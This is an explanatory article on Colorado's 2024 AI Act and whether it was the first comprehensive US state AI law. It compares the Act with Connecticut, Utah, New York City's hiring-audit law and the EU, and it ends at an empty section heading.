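# Was Colorado's SB 24-205 the first comprehensive US state AI law?

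## What did Colorado's 2024 act require?

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, also called the Colorado AI Act, was a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or something comparable. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, and it became widely known as the first comprehensive AI law in a US state. The label fits if "comprehensive" means that the act put duties on both the makers and the users of AI across many kinds of important decisions, which no state had done before. But the act dealt almost entirely with discrimination, not with AI in general. The legislature repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026, before any of its duties applied.

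Before the signing, Consumer Reports, in *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*, called the bill the first in the nation to protect consumers from high-risk AI in a wide range of circumstances. That is more exact than the popular claim that it was the first comprehensive state AI law. Whether even that holds depends on what counted as high-risk AI, which the act set out through a chain of definitions.

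### Which systems the act covered

The enrolled text (the final version, which goes to the governor) of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, decisions, recommendations or content, that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition covers both chatbots and credit models.

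The act limits high-risk AI systems to those that, in use, make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets something, or on its cost or terms, in one of eight fields: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI output is a "substantial factor" if it assists in making the decision and can alter the outcome.

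The "substantial factor" test is easy to meet. A system can meet it even if a human signs off on every decision, because the definition includes any AI-generated prediction or recommendation about a person that serves as a basis for the decision. The act excludes systems that perform a narrow procedural task, and systems that look for patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing a human assessment. It also lists eighteen excluded technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and chatbots with a policy against harmful content. But the list doesn't apply if the technology makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one, so it excludes nothing that the main definition didn't already exclude. A spreadsheet add-in that used AI to rank tenants, for example, would have been high-risk.

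The act targeted algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact, resulting from the use of an AI system, that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic such as age, race, sex, disability, religion or limited proficiency in English. Because the definition covered only unlawful treatment or impact, the act mostly relied on existing civil rights law for its idea of discrimination and added duties to look for it. Testing one's own system for bias did not count as discrimination, and neither did using a system solely to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity.

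### What developers and deployers owed

A developer was a person doing business in Colorado who built an AI system or substantially modified one. (A deliberate change counted as substantial if it created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, so a company that bought a model and retrained it could become a developer too.) Most of the developer's duties ran to its customers. It had to give them a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and its known harmful ones, along with documentation covering:

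- the general types of training data, and how the developer had checked the data for bias
- the system's known limitations, including risks of discrimination
- how the developer had evaluated the system before release
- how people should use it, should not use it, and should monitor it

The developer had to give deployers enough information, as far as feasible, to write their own impact assessments. It also had to post a public summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If it learned that a system already in use had caused or probably caused discrimination, it had ninety days to disclose the risks to the attorney general and every deployer it knew of. It could withhold trade secrets.

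A deployer, meaning a person doing business in Colorado who used a high-risk system, had more duties. It needed a risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It had to complete an impact assessment for each system and repeat it every year and within ninety days of a substantial modification. The assessment covered the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, its performance metrics, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, and the monitoring after launch. The deployer had to keep these records for three years after it last used the system. It also had to check every year that the system was not causing discrimination, and report any discrimination it found to the attorney general within ninety days of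 finding it.

People on the receiving end got notice before the decision. The deployer had to tell them that a high-risk system would make the decision or help to make it, and describe the system in plain language. If the decision went against them, they were entitled to three further things:

- a statement of the principal reasons, including how far and in what way the AI contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from
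- a chance to correct wrong personal data
- an appeal, with human review where technically feasible, unless an appeal was against the person's own interest (for example because delay might endanger life)

The act also imposed a general duty on developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. For developers, the duty covered only risks from the intended and contracted uses. The act did not define reasonable care, a standard familiar from negligence law. Because the duty concerned conduct, a deployer did not automatically breach it if its system turned out to discriminate.

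The act created a rebuttable presumption instead of defining reasonable care. If the attorney general sued a company that had complied with its section of the act and with any rules the attorney general had made, the court would presume that the company had used reasonable care. The attorney general could still try to prove otherwise, for example by showing that a deployer had found a problem in its own assessment and nobody had acted on it. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), presents the paperwork mainly as the way to earn this presumption. The statute also made each item mandatory, so a deployer that skipped its impact assessment would have lost the presumption and committed a separate violation.

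The act also gave companies an affirmative defense they could raise after a violation. A company had to prove that it had found and cured the violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or internal review. It also had to prove that it otherwise complied with a recognized risk framework. This requirement was slightly stricter than the one for the risk management program, because a company relying on the NIST framework also had to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, unless it used an equivalent framework or one designated by the attorney general.

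### A rejected applicant in Denver

Suppose a Denver company with 300 employees buys a tool that reads job applications and scores them from 0 to 100. Recruiters interview people who score above 70. A 57-year-old woman who lives in Aurora scores 58, and the company turns her down.

The tool is high-risk because its score is a prediction about a Colorado resident, recruiters use the score as a basis for deciding whom to interview, and employment is one of the act's eight fields. This is true even though a recruiter makes the final decision.

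Before the sale, the vendor, as developer, would have had to tell the company what types of data it had trained the tool on, how it had tested for bias and what the tool was unsuited for. If the vendor's later testing showed that the tool had probably been marking down older applicants, the vendor would have had ninety days to tell the attorney general and all its known customers.

As the deployer, the company would have needed a risk management program and a completed impact assessment for the tool. Before deciding, it would have had to tell the applicant that an AI system would play a substantial part in the decision. After rejecting her, it would have had to give her the reasons, including how the score contributed and the types and sources of the data behind it.

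She could then have corrected an error, such as an employment gap that the tool had wrongly detected in her résumé, and appealed to a human reviewer. The act set no deadline for the appeal and no standard for deciding it, and it did not require the company to keep the job open in the meantime. So the appeal might have come too late for this vacancy.

She could not have sued the company for breaking the act, which ruled out private suits and gave the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce it. The act classed violations as deceptive trade practices under the state's consumer protection law. Her rights under ordinary employment discrimination law would not have changed. If she had sued under that law, the company could not have relied on the presumption or the affirmative defense, because both applied only in cases the attorney general brought under the act. The statement of reasons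 might have been useful evidence for her.

### Who got relief, and the one duty that went wider

The act exempted some deployers with fewer than fifty full-time-equivalent employees from the risk management program, the impact assessment, the annual review and the public website statement. To qualify, a deployer could not train the system on its own data, had to keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, and had to give consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied. If the Denver company had employed 30 people and met these conditions, it would still have had to use reasonable care and give the applicant notice, reasons and an appeal.

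An insurer was "in full compliance" with the act if it was subject to an existing Colorado statute on insurers' use of outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models, and to the insurance commissioner's rules under that statute. So although insurance was one of the act's eight fields, the insurance statute and rules largely governed insurers instead. As worded, the clause applied even to an insurer's hiring tools, which seems odd for a provision about insurance regulation.

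The act treated banks and credit unions as compliant only if a regulator examined them under published guidance or rules on high-risk AI that were at least as strict as the act. The guidance or rules also had to require regular audits for discrimination and steps to mitigate it. The act also exempted systems that federal agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved. Some work on federal contracts was exempt too, unless the system helped to make decisions about jobs or housing.

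One duty was not limited to high-risk systems. Anyone who deployed or supplied an AI system intended to interact with consumers had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. The rule covered a shop's customer service bot even if the bot played no part in consequential decisions. This duty is the only part of the enacted text that seems to regulate AI as such.

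### What the legislature cut

The bill was originally much closer to a general AI law. The first version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, which Senator Rodriguez introduced on April 10, 2024, had a separate part on general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many tasks and that other businesses can build into their products. From January 1, 2026, their developers would have had to document training and testing, share technical information with businesses building on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a detailed summary of the training content. Free and open-source models would have been exempt if their developers made the parameters public. Developers of generative systems would have had to mark synthetic images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, and deployers would have had to disclose synthetic content to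 consumers. Several of these clauses closely resemble provisions in the EU AI Act.

Two amendments removed all of this. Each replaced everything below the bill's enacting clause with new text, so the cuts appear as omissions from the new version. The Senate Judiciary Committee adopted amendment L.001, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, on April 24. It kept lighter duties for general-purpose models, which no longer covered the model's architecture and number of parameters. The full Senate adopted L.003, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment*, which made the deepest cuts, on May 2.

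| Provision | Introduced, April 10 | L.001, April 24 | L.003, May 2 | As passed, May 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, lighter | None | None |
| Developer marks synthetic content | Yes, machine-readable | Yes, without "machine-readable" | None | None |
| Deployer discloses synthetic content | Yes | None | None | None |
| Fields of decision | Ten | Ten | Eight | Eight |
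| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | Any AI system | High-risk systems only | Any AI system | Any AI system |
| Appeal of an adverse decision | None | Yes | Yes, but the person must show a material error to get human review | Yes, without that burden |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and district attorneys | Same | Attorney general alone | Attorney general alone |
| Start of the main duties | July 1, 2025 | October 1, 2025 | February 1, 2026 | February 1, 2026 |

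Amendment L.003 removed two fields, criminal justice and essential goods and services. L.001 had listed sentencing, parole, probation and release decisions under criminal justice, and had narrowed essential goods and services to utilities such as water, heat and internet access. L.003 also added the relief for small deployers, insurers and banks.

Although other amendments narrowed the bill, the act as passed regulated AI in consequential decisions more broadly than the bill as introduced. The original bill covered only systems that a developer had "specifically developed and marketed", or substantially modified, for consequential decisions, and an AI output had to be a "key factor" in a human's decision-making. An employer who pasted résumés into an ordinary chatbot and asked for a ranking would probably not have been covered. L.001 based coverage on what a system does when deployed, and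 lowered the "key factor" requirement to a factor that assists the decision and can alter its outcome. It also added the right to appeal, and L.003 added the right to correct data.

Further changes between May 3 and May 8 loosened some requirements and tightened others. L.003 had defined algorithmic discrimination as a condition that "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment, while the final text requires that the use of the system actually result in such treatment. L.003 had also let a company claim the affirmative defense merely for discovering a violation, but the final text requires the company to cure it. For insurers, the final text replaced a test of equivalence to the act's own requirements with a simpler test of whether they are subject to the insurance statute.

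Only one of the seventeen witnesses at the bill's House committee hearing on May 4 spoke in support of it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024). The state's AFL-CIO, a union federation, and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Eleven witnesses asked for amendments, including the technology trade group TechNet, the bankers' association, the ACLU of Colorado and the governor's technology office. The committee voted 7 to 4 to advance the bill.

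The Senate passed the bill on May 3, by 23 to 11, and the House passed an amended version on May 8, by 41 to 22. The Senate accepted the House's changes the same day, 35 to 0, and repassed the bill 28 to 7. Final passage came four weeks after the bill was introduced. Polis signed it nine days later, with a letter setting out his reservations.

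## Where did the bill and its "first comprehensive" label come from?

Colorado took most of its bill from Connecticut, and people had applied the "first comprehensive" label to laws or bills in two other states before they applied it to Colorado's.

In 2023 the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on privacy and technology policy, convened a bipartisan group of lawmakers from several states to discuss AI. About 30 took part, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*, which traces the Colorado act to this group. The forum's *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems* credits two senators, Robert Rodriguez of Colorado and James Maroney of Connecticut, with leading the consultations behind the act.

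At a hearing in April 2024, Rodriguez told colleagues that he had been working with Maroney on the legislation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He wanted to assure them that Colorado was not going into AI regulation alone, but the state was alone by the time his bill passed.

*The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief from FPF (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024), describes Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 as the model for Colorado's bill. (Keir Lamont of FPF is not Ned Lamont, the governor of Connecticut.) Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the bill traced back to model legislation from an HR technology company. Workday, which sells HR software, told the paper that it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Both statements could be true, since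 Colorado's text came through Connecticut, but neither establishes how much of the wording a company supplied.

### How closely the two bills matched

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the committee version of SB 2, reads much like the Colorado act. Both define an AI system in the same words, split duties between developers and deployers, require reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and presume reasonable care if a company has completed the required paperwork. Even small details match, such as the requirement that deployers keep their impact assessments for three years.

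Most of the Connecticut Senate's changes to its bill also appeared in Colorado's bill about a week later. LegiScan, which tracks state bills, lists two sets of Senate amendments in *CT SB00002* (2024), adopted on April 17 and April 24. The Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA), an employers' group that objected to the bill's regulatory sections, described the first set in *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) and the version the Senate passed in *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024).

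| Change | Connecticut | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties start October 1, 2025, not July 1 | April 17 | April 24 |
| People can appeal an adverse decision | April 17 | April 24 |
| "Essential goods and services" shrinks to utilities | April 17 | April 24 |
| Deployers no longer have to disclose synthetic content | April 17 | April 24 |
| A system is high-risk if it is a "substantial factor" in a decision | April 24 | April 24 |
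| Utilities disappear from the fields covered | April 24 | May 2 |
| People can correct wrong data | April 24 | May 2 |
| Some employers with fewer than 50 staff get relief | April 24 | May 2 |

This pattern suggests Colorado's drafters were copying Connecticut's amendments as they came out, though the two senators may have been working from a shared draft.

The bills diverged on May 2, when Colorado's Senate cut the rules on general-purpose models, synthetic content and criminal justice decisions. Connecticut's SB 2 kept all three. It would have required developers of general-purpose models to reduce risks, keep material such as child pornography out of the training data and reach appropriate levels of performance and safety, according to MultiState's *Connecticut's AI Vision*. Open-source software was exempt.

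SB 2 also covered subjects that the Colorado act did not, so by range of subjects the failed bill was the more comprehensive of the two. It would have made it a crime to spread AI-made intimate images of people without their consent, or deceptive AI-made media about candidates shortly before an election. It would also have created an AI advisory council, a "Connecticut Citizens AI Academy" and a state computing cluster, and required state agencies to study uses of generative AI.

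Rice and colleagues cite the developer's duty to report discrimination to the attorney general as one way Colorado went beyond SB 2. That can be true only of later versions of SB 2, because the committee version already had this duty, with the same ninety-day deadline, even where a system had only probably caused discrimination. Connecticut's April 17 amendment limited reports to discrimination that a company found had actually occurred, as CBIA noted. Colorado required developers to report probable discrimination too, as SB 2's committee version had, so its rule went further than the amended bill's.

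The committee version was tougher in two other ways. It covered "unjustified" differential treatment, while Colorado's final text covers only "unlawful" treatment. It also let people take complaints about deployers to Connecticut's human rights commission, which CBIA called a back-door right to sue. The April 17 amendment removed that route and left enforcement to the attorney general alone, as Colorado's final law does.

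### How SB 2 died

SB 2 passed its early votes easily. The legislature's General Law Committee approved it 22 to 0 on March 12, 2024, and the Judiciary Committee approved it 29 to 6 on April 22. Two days later the Senate passed it 24 to 12, with every Democrat in favor and every Republican against.

The serious opposition came from Governor Lamont, a Democrat. He thought the bill premature and preferred federal action or a joint effort by several states, according to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024). Maroney had narrowed the bill that week, but not enough to gain Lamont's support. The technology industry was divided. Microsoft and IBM supported the bill, Google had moved from opposition to neutrality, and the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, opposed it. The House speaker, Matt Ritter, seemed willing to hold a vote unless the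 administration said outright that Lamont would veto the bill.

Lamont then told a reporter, "I'm just not convinced that you want 50 states each doing their own thing" (Lazzaro, 2024, *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out*). He added that he was not convinced Connecticut should go first, and he worried that AI startups would choose Georgia or Texas instead. The House never voted on SB 2, which died when the session ended on May 8 (CBIA, 2024, *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House*).

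Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat* reports that Colorado's House had advanced its own bill the evening before. Colorado's legislature gave the bill final approval on the day Connecticut's session ended. If Connecticut's House had passed SB 2 and Lamont had signed it before May 17, Connecticut would probably have received the label.

Maroney tried again in 2025. The Senate passed that bill too, but another veto threat stopped it in the House, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025).

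### What Connecticut passed in 2026

Connecticut finally got an AI law on May 27, 2026, when Lamont signed Senate Bill 5, thirteen days after Colorado repealed its act. (That is the date in the bill record on BillTrack50; the law firm Holland & Knight gives May 29.) It is a very different law from SB 2. The official text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), includes these rules:

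- Companies selling AI subscriptions must disclose key terms, such as usage limits, before a customer signs up or renews.
- Companies that train the largest models may not punish staff who report catastrophic risks, and the biggest of these companies must set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 1, 2027.
- From the same date, providers of AI companions (chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user) must have ways to detect signs of suicide risk and refer users to help. If users could mistake the chatbot for a person, the provider must also keep telling them that it is an AI.

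The closest link to SB 2 is a set of rules on AI in employment decisions, which apply to systems deployed from October 1, 2027. Holland & Knight describes them as disclosure rules, with no required risk assessments or internal governance and no mention of algorithmic discrimination. By contrast, Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) says companies must set up governance programs and risk assessments.

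The law firms Hunton and Faegre Drinker both called the new law "comprehensive". If Holland & Knight is right about its contents, the two firms are now using the word for a law that lacks the central duties of SB 2 and the Colorado act.

### Who used the label, and when

The earliest claim was about a Utah act that mainly concerned telling people when they are dealing with generative AI. In March 2024, a week after the governor signed it, the law firm Manatt called it "the first comprehensive state law on AI in the U.S." in *Utah Enacts First AI Law*. But Manatt also noted that the act did not cover AI used behind the scenes to decide who is eligible for a service, and predicted state laws "with broader reach". The Connecticut and Colorado bills mainly targeted AI used for such decisions.

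In April, StateScoop's *Connecticut Senate passes unique bill on private sector AI use* made the claim about Connecticut's SB 2, saying it would become the first law in the country to comprehensively regulate private companies' use of AI. The article also quoted Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, who said more specifically that the bill could become "the first broad AI bias law in the nation". By then, Lazzaro had also called the EU AI Act the first comprehensive AI legislation to pass anywhere.

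Before the governor signed Colorado's bill, IAPP called it "landmark" and a possible model for other states, but did not call it comprehensive.

FPF put "First Comprehensive U.S. Law" in the headline of its announcement that Polis had signed the bill. The text below made a narrower claim, that this was the first comprehensive US law to set explicit guardrails against discriminatory outcomes from AI. In the July brief, Rice and colleagues called it the first US law to regulate high-risk AI systems comprehensively. FPF, which had convened the lawmakers and had an obvious interest in the result, therefore qualified the claim in both texts, though not in the headline. *Colorado's SB24-205*, a July 2024 New Mexico Legislature slide deck for state legislators, omitted any such qualification. It described the act as "recognized as" the first comprehensive AI legislation in the United States, without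 naming anyone who had recognized it.

Governor Polis's signing letter of May 17 called the bill "among the first in the country" to attempt regulation on such a scale, not the first. Much of the letter set out his reservations. He worried about the effect on an industry he said was driving important advances, and he warned, much as Lamont had in arguing for a veto, that a patchwork of state rules could dampen innovation and competition. According to Rice and colleagues, he also wanted lawmakers to reconsider whether the act should focus mainly on intentional discrimination. As passed, it also seemed to cover disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice falls harder on one group. Polis hoped the act would further a national conversation, and that industry and others would use the time before February 2026 to "fine tune the provisions", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado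 AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

Bloomberg Law called the rules "the most far-reaching" on AI in the nation, which compares them with other laws but doesn't imply that the act covers everything. The act's sponsors used the same words in June, in Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), and used "comprehensive" only for the measures inside the act. A legal article on JD Supra called the act "perhaps the first comprehensive regulation" of AI at state level. The "perhaps" was reasonable, because the article also listed earlier, narrower rules such as Illinois's law on AI in video interviews and New York City's on automated hiring tools. According to Lazzaro, 18 states had narrow AI laws before Colorado acted.

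### What people meant by "comprehensive"

The word "comprehensive" probably came from privacy law. US federal privacy rules mostly go sector by sector, with one law for health records and another for credit reports. When states began to pass laws covering personal data across most of the economy, people called them "comprehensive" to mark the contrast, not to claim that they dealt with every privacy harm.

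Many of the people behind the AI bills had worked on those privacy laws. Rodriguez was a main sponsor of the Colorado Privacy Act, and Maroney led the effort to pass Connecticut's privacy law in 2022. Rice and colleagues compare the AI act's deployers and developers with privacy law's "controllers", which decide how to use personal data, and "processors", which handle it for them. Given this overlap, the label probably came from privacy law, though none of these people seems to have said so outright.

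The label fits the act fairly well in the privacy-law sense. The act covered decisions in eight fields, from jobs to legal services. Privacy laws usually apply only to companies above a revenue or data threshold. Rice and colleagues point out that Colorado's AI act had no such threshold, although it exempted some small deployers from some of its duties. Manatt's claim for Utah also seems less strange in this sense, because Utah's disclosure rules applied across industries too.

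The New Mexico slides give a different reason for the word. They report that people regarded the act as comprehensive because it made both developers and deployers of AI products responsible for assessing and disclosing risks of discrimination, "whether a private or government entity". This is accurate for developers and deployers, and helps distinguish the act from Utah's, but it is less certain for government entities. The duties fell on a "person doing business" in Colorado, and the definition of a person quoted by the Coalition for Healthcare Communication lists individuals, businesses and "any other legal or commercial entity" without mentioning public bodies.

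Others used "comprehensive" to mean covering a wide range of subjects. Lazzaro contrasted SB 2 with the narrow laws of other states because it dealt with general-purpose models, deepfakes and job training as well as high-risk systems. The firms that called Connecticut's 2026 law comprehensive likewise stressed how many kinds of AI it covered. Colorado's act is not very comprehensive in this sense, since nearly all of it concerned discrimination.

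Some lawyers were wary of the word "comprehensive". In 2025 the law firm Reed Smith put it in quotation marks when it wrote that Colorado was the first state to pass a "comprehensive" AI law. But the firm did not dispute that Colorado was ahead of other states, and said that none of Utah's AI laws came close in comprehensiveness. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication wrote that the act "is at its core anti-discrimination legislation", but also called it the first state legislation to address the use of AI broadly. These two descriptions are compatible, because a law can cover AI in many parts of the economy while addressing only one kind of harm.

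## How does the act compare with the laws of Utah, New York City and the European Union?

Utah and New York City regulated AI before Colorado did, and the European Union regulated far more of it. Utah's law would not cover the hiring tool from the Denver example, which scores applicants from 0 to 100 and sends those above 70 to interview. The New York City and EU laws would both cover it, but with very different requirements.

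### Utah: telling people that they are talking to a machine

Utah's governor signed SB 149 on March 13, 2024 (Utah Legislature, *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2024), two months before Polis signed Colorado's act. Utah's law took effect on May 1, 2024, so it imposed binding duties, which Colorado's act never did.

Those duties depend on a narrow definition. In the enrolled text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), generative AI means a system trained on data that interacts with a person through text, audio or visual communication, and that generates unscripted, human-like output with little or no human oversight. Two disclosure rules follow:

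- Anyone who uses such a system in an activity that the state's Division of Consumer Protection oversees must admit that it is AI if the person dealing with it asks.
- Anyone who provides the services of a licensed or state-certified occupation must disclose the AI without being asked, aloud at the start of a conversation or by electronic message before a written exchange.

Utah's law also prevents a business that breaks a consumer protection statute enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection from defending itself by arguing that generative AI made the false statement or carried out the forbidden act. A similar clause in the criminal code lets a court convict someone who commits an offense with the help of generative AI, or who intentionally prompts it to commit one. The division can fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation of the AI rules. A court can impose the same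 fine and make the business give up money it earned through the violation.

Much of the rest of Utah's act promotes AI. It created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run a "learning laboratory", in which companies can test products under agreements that reduce fines or give them time to fix a violation before any penalty. An agreement lasts up to twelve months, and the office can extend it once for another twelve.

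If the Denver company were in Salt Lake City, it would owe the applicant nothing under the act, because its tool never interacts with her and so does not count as generative AI. Even if a chatbot had interviewed her, the duty to answer her question might not have applied, because a job application is not clearly a consumer matter. The act also has a much broader definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and the hiring tool would meet it. But the act uses this definition only for the office and its laboratory, so the vendor could apply for lenient treatment even though it has no duties under the act.

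Utah narrowed the disclosure rules a year later. In late March 2025, Governor Cox signed two amending bills, SB 226 and SB 332, and a separate law on mental health chatbots, according to Gluck's *Overview of Utah’s 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), written for the Future of Privacy Forum. Disclosure is now mandatory only if a consumer explicitly asks or the interaction is "high-risk", such as one involving legal, financial or medical advice, according to an update to *Utah’s Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) by BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) also give businesses a safe harbor for certain disclosures.

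Utah's law has a better claim than Colorado's to being the first state law on private companies' use of AI across many industries, but it can hardly be called comprehensive. It deals with deception, so a company could comply with it fully while using a tool that rejected every applicant over 50.

### New York City: a yearly test for hiring tools

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 on November 10, 2021, two and a half years before Colorado acted. The mayor neither signed nor vetoed it. The law was due to take effect in January 2023, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) needed two rounds of public comment to write the detailed rule. That rule took effect on July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), and enforcement began the same day.

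New York City's law and rule, both reproduced in *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), forbid an employer or employment agency to screen people with an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must let candidates request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, as Wright and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024). Fines start at up to $500 and rise to as much as $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

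#### How the bias audit works

The auditor first calculates a selection rate for each group, meaning the share of its applicants who advance. The auditor then compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If 40 of 100 applicants in one group advance and 60 of 100 advance in the group with the highest selection rate, the first group's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67. The auditor calculates this ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

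Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.67 could keep using the tool without breaking the local law. But anyone suing the employer under ordinary discrimination law could use the published ratio as evidence.

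Ratios for small groups are also unstable. In the city's worked example, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.789. If one more advanced, the ratio would be about 0.90. The rule therefore lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in practice often means Indigenous applicants.

For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide the disparity that the audit is supposed to find. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, the median score is 55, and half of each group scores above it. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if applicants need a score above 70 to get an interview, and 30 men and 15 women score that high, women advance at half the rate of men.

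#### The same applicant in New York

New York City's rule would cover the hiring tool if recruiters interviewed everyone who scored above 70 and nobody else, because it applies when an employer relies solely on a tool's output. It also applies when the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment. If the recruiters gave equal weight to the score, a writing sample and a reference, the tool would fall outside the city's law, but Colorado's "substantial factor" test would still have covered it.

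The 57-year-old applicant would get her notice and could look up the audit, but the audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, not age. If the median score were 55, her score of 58 would count as a favorable result even though the company rejected her. She would have no right under the local law to learn the reasons for the rejection, correct her data or appeal.

#### What happened once the law applied

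Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each one's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices sent only to applicants. After checking the results and emailing the employers, the team had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may look different.

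The 95% of employers without an audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its recruiters don't rely on the tool enough for the law to apply. Outsiders can't tell which, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

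The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers with bad results have an obvious reason not to post them, since the fine may cost less than a discrimination suit.

The results looked worse in a later and larger collection. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%, so this result contradicts the earlier figure less than it seems to.

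The quality of the data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these applicants could change a result by assuming that they all belonged to one group. In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants had not stated their group. If all 20 belonged to the less-selected group and none advanced, its selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and its impact ratio 0.56. If all 20 advanced, the ratio would be 0.83. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others. Some audits had little to do with real hiring, and at least one used randomly generated scores.

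In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about AI hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

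DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits.) It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint. That may change, because DCWP has a larger budget and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

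Colorado's broader test would have made it harder for companies to argue that their tools were out of scope. But Colorado did not require deployers to publish their impact assessments, so nobody outside the attorney general's office could have done a count like the Cornell one.

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls Local Law 144 "first-in-the-nation", which is a fair description of a law that requires employers to audit hiring tools for bias. The law preceded Colorado's act, but it is a city law about one kind of decision, so it does not refute the claim that Colorado's was the first comprehensive state AI law.

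### Older state laws on single sectors

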